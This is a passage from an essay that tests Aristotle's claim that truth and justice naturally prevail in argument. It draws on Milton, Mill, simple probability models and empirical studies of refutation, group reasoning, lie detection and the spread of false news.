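| Jurors swear to use their best understanding, so they need not follow the written law exclusively. | That phrase only saves jurors from perjury if they do not know what the law means. |
| Fairness and universal law never change, but written laws often do. | Nobody chooses what is good in itself, only what is good for himself. |
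| True justice is beneficial, and a written law that falls short of it does not do the work of a law. | Not applying a law is no different from not having it. |
| A juror is like an assayer of silver, who separates true justice from counterfeit. | It does not pay to outsmart the doctor, because a habit of disobedience does more harm than his mistakes. |
| The better man abides by unwritten laws. | The best laws forbid people to try to be wiser than the laws. |

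Aristotle gives similar advice about witnesses. A speaker without witnesses should say that probabilities cannot be bribed, and a speaker with them should say that probabilities cannot be put on trial. Aristotle concludes that a speaker can always find useful evidence.

This looks a lot like the training that Aristotle condemns in II.24. Mirhady rejects the comparison, arguing that Aristotle is sketching reasonable arguments on both sides, which jurors ought to consider before they decide. An example from I.13 supports him. A man wearing a ring raises his hand to strike someone, or strikes him. Under the letter of the law the ring counts as a metal weapon and he is guilty of a serious crime, but Aristotle says that in fairness he is innocent. This man needs the arguments in the left-hand column. Someone whose powerful neighbour wants the court to overlook a sound law needs the ones on the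 right. Since the written law may favour either the just or the unjust party, a manual with only one column would leave some honest litigants without the arguments they need.

Mirhady's defence works better for some pairs of arguments than for others. The comparison with the doctor gives jurors a real reason to be wary of exceptions, even attractive ones, but the argument that people choose only what is good for themselves does not. Mirhady thinks an Aristotelian would have to concede the opposing point about fairness, and that the speaker avoids it by treating it as irrelevant in a courtroom. That may win votes, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think the verdict would be just.

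The chapter doesn't require a speaker to work out whether his side is just before he chooses a set of arguments, so the rule against base persuasion depends entirely on his character. Neither set has more arguments than the other, so if the truth has an advantage in these disputes, it has to come from how well the arguments fit the case. An appeal to fairness is convincing for a man who happened to be wearing a ring when he hit someone, but much less so for one who had wrapped his fist in metal.

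### An advantage is not a guarantee

Even if the truth is naturally stronger, its advocates have to learn the other side's case, including its tricks, because a natural advantage doesn't guarantee a win. An accuser may have much better evidence and still lose because he can't explain what is wrong with a spurious refutation. Aristotle mentions bad verdicts in the same sentence as the natural strength of the truth, so he clearly never thought that it would win unaided.

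This answer seems right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because someone who believes that truth has an advantage could blame its every defeat on a poor advocate. To test the claim, one would have to measure skill by something other than who won, perhaps by having the same people argue for both true and false claims.

Training in both sides also helps dishonest speakers, who learn which objections to expect. Aristotle's position holds only if this training helps honest speakers at least as much. His account of refutation gives some reason to think it does. An honest speaker who practises the opposing case will often find real faults in it that he can expose, while a dishonest speaker mostly learns where he will have to bluff. But this advantage matters only if the jury can recognise a bluff when somebody points it out.

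The misuse objection is that training people to argue both sides gives unjust people a weapon. Aristotle replies that people can misuse every good thing except virtue, but this does little to meet the objection. Dow's account excludes slander from the art of rhetoric, but a speaker can also mislead people with relevant arguments. Aristotle more or less concedes the problem when he says that moral purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist, while someone can be called a "rhetorician" for either.

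A remark in *Rhetoric* I.12 suggests a better reply. Aristotle includes people who lack eloquence among the victims wrongdoers choose, because they will not prosecute, or will settle, or will lose. Dishonest Athenians could already learn tricks from the handbooks or buy a speech, so refusing to teach rhetoric to honest people would have made honest people easier to rob. This reply is weaker if the teaching spreads tricks that few people know, or if only the rich can afford it.

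### Experiments on refutation

Aristotle's advice assumes that answering an opponent's arguments is worthwhile. In a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared messages that gave only one side with messages that also discussed the other. Two-sided messages were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing arguments. Outside advertising, they were somewhat less persuasive if they mentioned those arguments without refuting them. So raising the other side's case seems to be a mistake unless the speaker can answer it.

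In 2019, Philipp Schmid's group at the University of Erfurt published six online experiments, with 1,773 participants, on what happens when the opponent is present. Five concerned vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria, and one concerned climate change. Participants stated their attitudes and intentions before and after a debate with someone who denied the science. In one condition, no advocate for science took part. In the others, the advocate replied with facts, exposed the denier's technique, or did both. For example, when the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or explain that no medical product can meet that standard. The second reply is quite close to what Aristotle does with the strong man's plea.

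On average, replying to the denier reduced the damage to attitudes by 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.60) and to intentions by 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68), compared with not replying. The estimates for each kind of reply are smaller because their comparison groups included people who had seen the other kind. Replying with facts reduced the damage to attitudes by 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) and to intentions by 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43). Exposing the denier's technique reduced both by 0.31. Combining the two kinds of reply was not detectably better than using one, and there was no sign that replies backfired, even among people with little confidence in vaccines.

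Although refutation helped, in five of the six experiments the debate still usually left people less favourable to the science than before, even when an advocate had replied. That may partly be because participants started out fairly favourable, which gave the denier more room to move them. The experiments also can't show whether refutation helps true claims more than false ones, because no group saw the denier refute the advocate. Where the disease was fictional, participants had no prior knowledge that might have helped them recognise the truth.

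Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, moved the dysomeria debate to mock television programmes in three laboratory experiments with 887 participants. In the first, with 101 psychology students, a reply again protected attitudes, but its effect on intentions was only marginally significant. The researchers found no evidence that having more advocates than deniers on the panel helped. Warning viewers about false balance, in which a programme gives equal weight to positions with unequal evidence, did help. Athenian courts ran a similar risk when they gave both litigants equal speaking time, measured by a water clock.

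A reply can work even if it is hostile. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans, three about vaccination and one about genetically modified food. Hostile replies still reduced the damage from misinformation, which was itself still damaging when hostile. Most of the pooled effects of hostility were below 0.2 standard deviations, although hostility consistently made messages seem less competent. Schmid worked on all of these studies and mostly used the same invented disease, so they are not independent replications.

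Little and Sulik (2025), who come from outside that group, studied replies to a meme that asks why there are still monkeys if evolution is true. In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, they report that Americans who accepted evolution and others who denied it rated the replies, and overall found literal explanations of the flawed reasoning more persuasive than analogies that mimicked it. This is some evidence for explaining a fault directly instead of answering with a parallel case, which is one of Aristotle's four kinds of objection. But people who call a reply persuasive have not necessarily changed their minds.

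Estimates vary widely on how well corrections of scientific misinformation work. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a meta-analysis that put the effect at 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50), while another put it at 1.14 to 1.33. Critics of the smaller estimate counted 18 of 52 papers that had cited it as evidence that corrections are ineffective. That estimate is modest but clearly above zero, though smaller than the effect of an immediate reply in the 2019 debates.

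## Why might the truth have an advantage, and what could cancel it?

Aristotle never explains why true and just things should be naturally stronger. Perhaps true claims fit better with what people already know, or are easier to find evidence for. Opponents may also be able to expose falsehoods, or listeners may be on guard against them.

### Milton's confidence

In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton opposed an order of Parliament that required a licenser to approve every book before printing. He asks who ever knew Truth "put to the worse, in a free and open encounter", and says that refuting falsehood is the surest way to suppress it. In one respect he is more confident than Aristotle. He says that Truth needs only room to win, not stratagems, whereas Aristotle wrote a treatise on how to argue because he thought the truth often lost without one. But Milton goes on to praise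 a man who has worked hard to find his evidence, set out his reasons and defeated every objection, so he may be assuming that truth has a skilled advocate.

He also concedes that truth at first looks less plausible to prejudiced eyes than many errors, and that later ages do not often recover a truth that people have rejected. Nor did he extend his open encounter to everyone. He refused to tolerate Catholicism and was willing to have harmful books burned after publication. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, he was taking part in pre-publication censorship by 1649. This doesn't show that he was wrong about truth. His remark about first appearances is a bigger problem for the argument, because an encounter may end before anyone gets past their first impression.

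### Fitting what people already know

True statements never contradict each other, because they describe the same world, but a false statement contradicts at least one true statement and usually many. A listener who knows a lot about a subject therefore has some chance of catching a falsehood because it contradicts something he knows.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) suggests one way the truth could have an advantage. To understand a remark, a hearer has to call up some related beliefs, and he can check the remark against them with little extra effort. Suppose he thinks Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells him that Gil is only 22. He knows that medical training takes many years, so he must either doubt his friend or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. His choice depends on how much he trusts the friend and how sure he was that Gil is a doctor.

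The check takes little effort because it uses very few beliefs, so a hearer can accept a falsehood if he doesn't think of the relevant fact in time. He can also reject a surprising truth because it conflicts with something he wrongly believes. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, points out that some errors are intuitive. With nothing else to go on, most people would accept that they are standing on a flat surface, or that their distant ancestors looked much like them. A complicated truth is at a further disadvantage against a simple falsehood, because it may require a hearer to accept several unfamiliar premises when the falsehood requires only one familiar one.

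A speaker can also exploit the check. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend. Andy doubts it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, which makes the idea seem more plausible to him. Her remark would have the same effect even if Steve had no girlfriend and was going there to see his dentist.

### Finding evidence and inventing it

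Events leave traces that can support a true account. A man who repaid a loan may have a witness who saw him count out the coins, while a man who falsely claims he repaid has to bribe somebody to back him up and hope that the witness stands up to questioning. Sperber and colleagues note that true information is generally easier to manage, so a speaker who could achieve the same effect with a truth or a lie might do better to tell the truth.

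But an honest speaker has to defend what happened, while a speaker who cares only about persuading can choose the most convincing of many stories, including the true one.

An invented example shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose stories score from 0 to 100 for plausibility, with every score equally likely, and being true adds 20 points. An honest speaker has only the true story, which will score 70 on average. A liar who thinks of ten false stories and tells the most plausible one will average about 91. Real liars have less freedom, because known facts rule out many stories. Even so, true stories could be more plausible than false ones on average, yet less plausible than the false ones people choose to tell.

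Finding evidence takes work too. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, the economists Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) model a trial in which both sides, including the honest one, must spend resources to produce evidence. They usually assume that the honest side gets better evidence for the same spending, but they admit exceptions, such as asbestos litigation, where plaintiffs have difficulty proving that asbestos caused their illness even when it did.

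### Opponents who can answer

Any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a mistake in reasoning, so an opponent always has a fault to find. An argument for a true conclusion may have no faults, though honest people also argue badly. This is probably the best reason to think a debate between two speakers favours the truth more than a single speech does.

Refuting a claim often takes longer than making it. An accuser can say in ten seconds that a general took bribes, but the general may have to account for every payment he received that year. Where both sides have equal time, as in Athens, a litigant could make ten false accusations in ten minutes. If each took three minutes to answer, his opponent could answer only three, and the jury might assume he had no answer to the other seven.

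A well-trained opponent would choose which accusations to answer. He would look for the one the others depended on, or prove three of them false and ask the jury why it should believe the rest. Aristotle's exercises in arguing both sides are useful preparation for this, but they would not help against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly find.

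### Hearers on their guard

Aristotle trusted people's natural instinct for truth. The nearest modern theory is probably Mercier's. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) uses evidence from psychology and social science to argue that people check whether a message is plausible given what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate the arguments for it.

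He expects this for evolutionary reasons. People's interests often conflict, so anyone who believed everything they were told would be easy to exploit and would soon be harmed more than helped by listening to others. Since people do depend on what others tell them, they must have some way of accepting most helpful messages and rejecting most harmful ones. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but only because everyone watches where the others are going.

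Vigilance supports Aristotle's claim less than it seems to. A vigilant hearer might reject too much, and one who distrusted both litigants equally would give the honest one no advantage. Mercier thinks people are too hard to influence, and that they more often reject valuable messages, such as the evidence that vaccines work, than accept inaccurate ones. If he is right, vigilance mainly preserves people's existing beliefs, and it helps the truth only when those beliefs are mostly true or when people recognise a good argument against them.

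Hearers also can't check everything. Mercier says vigilance works less well on distant events, information of unknown origin and questions that had no practical importance for our ancestors. Vigilance can fail in ordinary life too. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking stranger who said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and needed a taxi to an emergency. The man gave him a business card, but no such doctor existed.

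Other writers think vigilance fails more often than Mercier allows. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, Pascal Boyer describes believers who seem to have abandoned their usual caution altogether, and mentions biases and inattention as standard explanations.

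The effort listeners make also matters. Sperber and colleagues expect people to do as little as possible to check information that is irrelevant to them. That fits Aristotle's complaint about jurors deciding other people's affairs. Perhaps the jurors were fairly good at judging truth but had little reason to try.

### Mill on suppression and rediscovery

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), is much less confident than Milton. He rejects Samuel Johnson's view that persecution is an ordeal which truth ought to pass through and always survives, calling it one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. He thinks Christianity survived in the Roman Empire only because the persecutions were short and far apart.

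Mill is writing about punishment and Milton about open debate, so they could both be right. But Mill also gives the example of Socrates, which is harder to reconcile with Milton's claim, because Socrates could answer his accusers in open court and Mill believes the jury honestly found him guilty.

Mill does allow truth one real advantage. People can stamp out a true opinion many times, but over the ages others will generally rediscover it, until it appears at a time when it can gain enough support to survive. Even if a truth had only a 10% chance of surviving each time it appeared, it would have about an 88% chance of surviving at least once in twenty appearances.

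Rediscovery favours truth only if errors reappear less often than truths do. Arbitrary errors probably do reappear less often. If everyone forgot a false story about who founded a city, nobody would have much reason to invent the same story again, whereas anyone who studied the heart carefully could rediscover that blood circulates. Intuitive errors, such as the belief that the earth is flat, are more likely to return. Rediscovery may also take centuries, which is too long to help a defendant in an Athenian trial.

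Mill also says that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. If so, we have no reason to expect the true side to attract better advocates.

### An illustration with two speakers

A simple model shows how the truth could be stronger and still lose through its advocate. The numbers are invented for illustration. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so log-odds of zero mean an even contest. Suppose that:

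log-odds that the true side wins = 0.4 + honest speaker's skill − opponent's skill

The 0.4 is the truth advantage. It gives these results:

| Honest speaker's skill, compared with the opponent's | Chance that the true side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 higher | 80% |
| Equal | 60% |
| 0.4 lower | 50% |
| 1 lower | 35% |

In the last row the truth is as strong as in the others, but the true side loses almost two cases in three. An equally skilled advocate would have raised its chance of winning from 35% to 60%, so it makes sense to blame the advocate for much of the difference. But the true side still loses 40% of evenly matched contests, and it would be unfair to blame the advocate for those losses. Aristotle says when the truth loses, it *necessarily* loses through its own advocates. That would follow only if the truth's advantage were so large that equally skilled advocates for the truth almost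 never lost.

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive a similar formula for trials. In one version of their model, the odds of winning are the product of three ratios, which represent the truth, the court's initial bias and the resources each side spends. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum like the one above, with spending in place of skill. If evidence increases in proportion to spending, an opponent can cancel a truth advantage of 0.4 by spending about one and a half times as much as the true side. Bias can also cancel the advantage: if the court initially thinks the true side half as likely to be right as its opponent, that side's chance in an otherwise even contest falls from 60% to 43%. The court in this model takes evidence at face value, regardless of how much each side spent to get it, so a rich liar can mislead it.

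Skill matters more in some institutions than in others. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, conclude that whether lawsuits achieve justice depends on how much the parties' efforts affect the outcome compared with who was really at fault. In the illustration, if skill counted for only a fifth as much, an honest speaker with a skill deficit of 1 would win 55% of the time instead of 35%. A court might reduce the effect of skill by stopping speakers who stray from the point, as Aristotle wanted.

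The model leaves out the important possibility that the truth advantage changes as speakers improve. Better speakers might expose more falsehoods, which would increase the advantage, or hide them better, which would reduce it. The model treats the advantage as fixed, so improving both speakers equally changes nothing.

### From one juror to 501

A large jury can turn a small advantage into near certainty. Suppose 501 jurors vote independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 99% of the time, because random errors on one side mostly cancel those on the other. This is an instance of the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. But if each juror has a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 1% of the time.

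If the log-odds formula describes how each juror votes, this makes the advocate's skill very important. A juror has a 55% chance of being right when the honest speaker's skill is about 0.2 lower than his opponent's, and a 45% chance when it is about 0.6 lower. That further loss of 0.4 in skill changes each juror's chance by only ten percentage points, but it turns an almost certain victory into an almost certain defeat.

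All of this depends on the jurors making their mistakes independently. Athenian jurors voted without formal deliberation, which helped, but they had all heard the same two speeches, and a clever lie could fool hundreds of them at once. Suppose that in half of all trials each juror has a 65% chance of being right, and that in the other half, when the liar is particularly good, the chance is 45%. A single juror is then right 55% of the time overall. But the majority is almost always right in the first half and almost always wrong in the second, so it is right only about 51% of the time.

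## Do people favour true claims when other people argue for them?

To test whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones, researchers need claims that are definitely true or false, and listeners who do not already know which. The best-known experiments on argument and persuasion had a different purpose, and many used matters of opinion.

### Strong and weak arguments

In the late 1970s and 1980s, the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think hard about a message. According to the model, the quality of the arguments matters most to people who are willing and able to think about them, while others rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In a standard experiment, participants receive either strong or weak arguments for requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate.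 The strong arguments are more persuasive, especially to students who expect to take the exam themselves.

This seems to support Aristotle, but whether it does depends on how the researchers decided which arguments were strong. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, they usually ran a pretest and classed arguments as strong or weak by whether they prompted mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable thoughts. So the main experiment shows only that arguments which appealed to one group of students also appeal to another group that is paying attention. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) includes the complaint that this is like discovering that bachelors are unmarried. Later meta-analyses pool many such experiments, which makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the circularity.

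The labels are not completely arbitrary. Some of the weak arguments describe consequences that don't matter to the participants, and irrelevance is a fault by most standards, including Aristotle's. Daniel O'Keefe, who pooled the studies of two-sided messages, proposed judging the arguments by some independent account of argument quality. That would remove the circularity, but it wouldn't measure truth, because a well-reasoned argument can have a false conclusion when the evidence is misleading. In the exam experiment, the researchers also don't know whether the conclusion that students ought to take the exam is true.

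The research is relevant to Aristotle's complaint about jurors deciding other people's affairs. Students attend most closely to arguments about the exam when it would affect them.

### When the right answer wins a discussion

With problems in logic and mathematics, researchers know the right answer. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied how groups solve problems, called these problems intellective and contrasted them with judgmental problems, which have no demonstrable answer. In 1986 he and his colleague Ellis listed the conditions that make an answer demonstrable. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

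When these conditions hold, one correct member is usually enough to convince a group, a pattern that researchers call "truth wins". When an answer is harder to demonstrate, the correct member may need an ally, a pattern called "truth-supported wins". In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead asked groups of four, and sets of four people working separately, to discover a rule. The groups were as good as the second-best individual at recognising correct hypotheses, and as good as the best at rejecting implausible ones. This may be because a member can refute a rule by pointing to a counterexample but can't quite prove one, since other rules might fit the same examples. A member who has found the right rule therefore depends on someone else seeing its merits.

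The most famous demonstration of "truth wins" uses the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while the 4 is consistent with the rule whatever letter is behind it.

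David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that few students solved this task alone, but most solved it in small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists their result with two later ones. The other figures in this table come from *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014).

| Problem | Right when working alone | Right in or after group discussion |
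|---|---|---|
| Selection task, Moshman and Geil | 9% | 70% |
| Selection task, a later study | 9% | 50% |
| Selection task, another later study | 20% | 63% |
| Logic puzzle, Swiss students | 22% | 63% |
| Arithmetic problem A, French ten-year-olds | 7% | 31% |
| Arithmetic problem B, same children | 13% | 61% |
| Arithmetic problem C, same children | 25% | 56% |

In the Swiss students' puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

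With 22% of people right on their own, the two patterns predict very different results. A random group of four has a 63% chance of including at least one person who is right (1 − 0.78⁴), but only a 21% chance of including at least two. Of the 22 groups, 14 (64%) reached the right answer. This is so close to 63% partly by luck, since the groups ranged from three to five people and three of the successful ones started with nobody right. The clearer evidence is that all 11 groups with at least one correct member adopted the right answer. In five of them, one student convinced companions who all agreed on the wrong answer.

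### Arguments or confidence?

Perhaps those students won because they sounded sure of themselves. Several earlier studies suggest that confidence matters even when it is misplaced. In one that Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Another study found that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

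Trouche and colleagues tested arguments without a speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. Each student answered and then read a printed argument by an earlier participant. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, and none contained phrases like "it's obvious". Students corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers after reading an argument for the right one, but abandoned none of 35 right answers after reading an argument for a wrong one.

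In a larger online experiment with the puzzle about Linda, 65 of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer switched to the right one after reading one argument, and 62 of them could then explain it properly. None of the 19 people who had been right switched. Among those who had been wrong, confident people were about as likely to change their minds as hesitant ones.

A control experiment suggests that the wording of the winning argument had little to do with its success. The researchers altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then showed people the same arguments. The argument that had changed so many minds was now invalid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people who had the right answer.

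Confidence did matter more on problem C, where the children who were right were no more confident than those who gave the tempting wrong answer, and groups with a correct member adopted the right answer in only 8 of 13 cases. The problem was modelled on a puzzle about a horse trader, who in the usual version buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but someone who says $10 can argue that he lost $10 by buying the horse back for more than he had sold it for. Because that argument sounds like a calculation, a child may find it harder to refute than a hunch.

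Trouche and colleagues also describe problems on which discussion doesn't help. In a study by Levin and Druyan, children did worse on a physics question after discussing it. The question depended on the difference between ordinary speed and the speed of rotation, which the children hadn't learned, and the wrong answer may have reflected a better grasp of the physics they did know. For some probability puzzles, arguments for the standard answer convince people no more than arguments against it do. Experts have long argued about some of those puzzles.

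Unlike litigants, the members of these groups all wanted the right answer. Motives are more mixed outside the laboratory. A team member may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right, as the business researcher Nate Meikle points out in an interview for *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022). *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* describes experiments that replaced discussion of the selection task with auctions in which participants competed for money. These participants learned as much as people in cooperative groups, but the researchers credit this partly to feedback from the payoffs, and Athenian jurors never received such feedback on their verdicts.

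A 2026 study, *Thinking together*, used news items rather than puzzles. Participants judged whether the items were true before and after they either discussed them in a group or wrote down their own reasons. According to the study's full title, group argumentation "boosts fake news recognition". Members of these groups, too, were all trying to be accurate, so we can learn little from the result about what happens when one member tries to deceive the rest.

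### Telling lies from truths

In a typical study of lie detection, some people tell true or false stories and others judge whether to believe them, with no training, equipment or way to look anything up. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true stories and 53% of the false ones.

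Police officers, judges and other professionals were no better than other people at telling lies from truths when judging the same statements. Seeing the speaker helped little. People were almost exactly at chance with silent video, and about as accurate with written transcripts as with video that had sound. Preparation helped liars, and a speechwriter might have given them similar help in Athens.

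A juror hears two speakers, which should make his task a little easier than judging one alone. Bond and DePaulo estimate that truths seem more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Suppose one litigant is honest, the other is lying, and the juror believes whichever seems more honest. If apparent honesty is normally distributed with the same spread for both, the juror will be right with probability Φ(0.24/√2), or about 57%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

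Condorcet's theorem implies that this small edge would make a large jury's majority vote almost certainly correct, but only if jurors erred independently, and they probably don't. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that these judgments depend more on the liar than on the judge. People believed liars who seemed credible more often than they believed honest people who didn't.

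Newer studies are at least as discouraging. For *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 people who each described one real bad experience and one invented one. Each of 246 participants then judged eight of these statements. They believed 59% of the true statements and 62% of the false ones, and rated both about equally credible, at 5.95 and 6.05 out of 10. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, unaided judges were right 46% of the time. An algorithm trained on a collection of statements was right 67% of the time, so the statements contained some evidence of lying that people failed to use.

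Unlike the group experiments, Bogaard's design ensured that the speakers on each side were equally able, because the same people told the true stories and the false ones. The true stories still had no advantage. This counts against the equal-skill version of Aristotle's claim where a speaker offers only his word. It is weaker evidence about arguments, because the speakers weren't trying to prove anything and nobody answered them. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that investigators can do better by asking questions that produce more detail, or that let them compare a statement with independent evidence.

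### Repetition

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 by having students rate the truth of plausible statements on several occasions. Repeated statements gained credibility whether they were true or false. Social media may produce the same effect. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* cites evidence that repeated exposure to false information has led many users to believe it.

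Repetition therefore favours whichever side can repeat its claims more often. If both sides have the same time to speak, as in an Athenian court, a litigant who repeats a falsehood has less time for other arguments. Gossip, advertising and social media have no such limit.

### False news on Twitter

In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a study of how true and false stories spread on Twitter. According to Science News, they examined about 126,000 cascades, each a tweet and all its retweets. The cascades concerned about 2,400 stories that at least one fact-checking organisation had verified or debunked. Some false stories reached tens of thousands of users, while no true story reached more than about 1,600. The researchers concluded that falsehood spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than truth.

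Part of that conclusion turned out to depend on the size of the cascades. A cascade is deep if the story passes along a long chain of people, and broad if many people share it at the same step. A bigger cascade is usually both broader and deeper because it contains more people. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that the differences in shape disappeared. They think true and false news spread by much the same process, but that false news is more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

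Measurements of shape have another weakness, because researchers have to infer who each user got the story from. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) reconstructed more than 40,000 of the same cascades and found that the choice of method affected their apparent structure. The difference in size is the more secure finding, because counting the people in a cascade requires no such inference. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* confirms that the false cascades were still bigger after the reanalysis.

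A study of the 2017 French presidential election, *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, found a similar gap. Users shared each fake story about 27 times on average and each article debunking one about 7 times. The researchers warn that they may have missed many debunking articles. They also identified only 4,888 shares of fake stories in a collection of 60 million political tweets.

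These studies are some evidence against the outcome version on social media, if winning means reaching more people. But people share stories for many reasons, including amusement and outrage, so they may not believe what they share. People who invent stories can also make them surprising, and false stories often reach readers without a reply. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) reports that false posts spread less when Twitter, now X, began attaching corrections written by users.

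### Checking the answer and hearing a reply

True claims do very well in some of these studies and badly in others. Much of this is probably because the studies differed in whether hearers could check the claim themselves and whether anybody argued against it.

| Type of study | Could hearers check the claim? | Did anyone argue against it? | Version of Aristotle's claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
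| Arguments ranked by pretest | No known answer | Usually not | None, though it shows when hearers attend to arguments |
| Printed arguments about puzzles | Yes | Only the hearer's own first answer | Equal-skill, roughly |
| Group discussion of puzzles | Usually | Yes | Outcome, among people who want the right answer |
| Lie detection | Hardly at all | No | Equal-skill, with almost no arguments |
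| News on Twitter | Sometimes, with effort | Sometimes, often later | Outcome, for sharing rather than belief |

None of these studies tests the normative version, because a record of what people believed or shared can't show what deserved to convince them. The materials version is easiest to assess for the puzzles, where every argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* expects correct answers to come with better arguments, provided people have all the relevant evidence, and describes this expectation as the assumption behind juries and scientific collaborations. Most of the problems in the paper supplied all the information needed to solve them, which trials rarely do.

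Being able to check an argument seems to matter more than having someone argue against you. The students in Paris read a single printed argument, with nobody there to defend it, and corrected almost half of their wrong answers. The children who discussed rotation had opponents to argue with, but they lacked the concept they needed to tell who was right, and the discussion made them do worse.

Arguing with someone in person still appears to change more minds than reading an argument. One printed argument about Linda changed the minds of 39% to 49% of the people who were wrong, depending on the experiment. In the discussion groups with a correct member, everyone who was wrong adopted the right answer. Some of them may only have gone along with the group, since the researchers had asked for a consensus, and fewer than half of all the students later solved two similar puzzles alone. But in a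 discussion people can ask what an argument means and hear answers to their objections. An opponent can also make a claim easier to check by telling hearers where to look, as the advocates for vaccination did when they exposed the denier's technique.

Access to records can have a similar effect. In *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996), only some groups could consult written summaries of the facts during their discussion. The summaries affected whether members accepted a fact that was new to them, but the effect depended on how familiar the topic was.

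The two sides in the puzzle experiments may not have been equally skilled. The people who argued for the right answer had solved the puzzle, so they may have been better at reasoning, and perhaps at explaining, than the people who argued for the wrong one. The altered puzzle partly addresses this concern, because the same well-written argument failed once it was invalid. But a clever person assigned to the wrong side would look for the most convincing mistake instead of reusing that argument, and nobody in these experiments was asked to do that.

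## Does the just side tend to win?

Experiments with puzzles can't test Aristotle's claim that just things are naturally stronger because, unlike puzzles, disputes about justice usually have no known answer. The just result of a trial depends partly on facts, such as who struck first, and partly on disputed moral judgements, such as whether a man who happened to be wearing a ring when he hit someone deserves the penalty for using a metal weapon.

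Researchers therefore use indirect ways to assess whether verdicts are correct. They can ask the judge who presided over a jury trial how he would have decided it. They can study people who were convicted and later exonerated, but this reveals only the mistakes that somebody investigated, and it misses guilty people whom juries acquitted. Or they can study a court that assigns lawyers roughly at random. If two similar groups of defendants get different results because they had different lawyers, the two sets of results can't both be just, even if nobody knows which is closer to just.

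### Judges and juries

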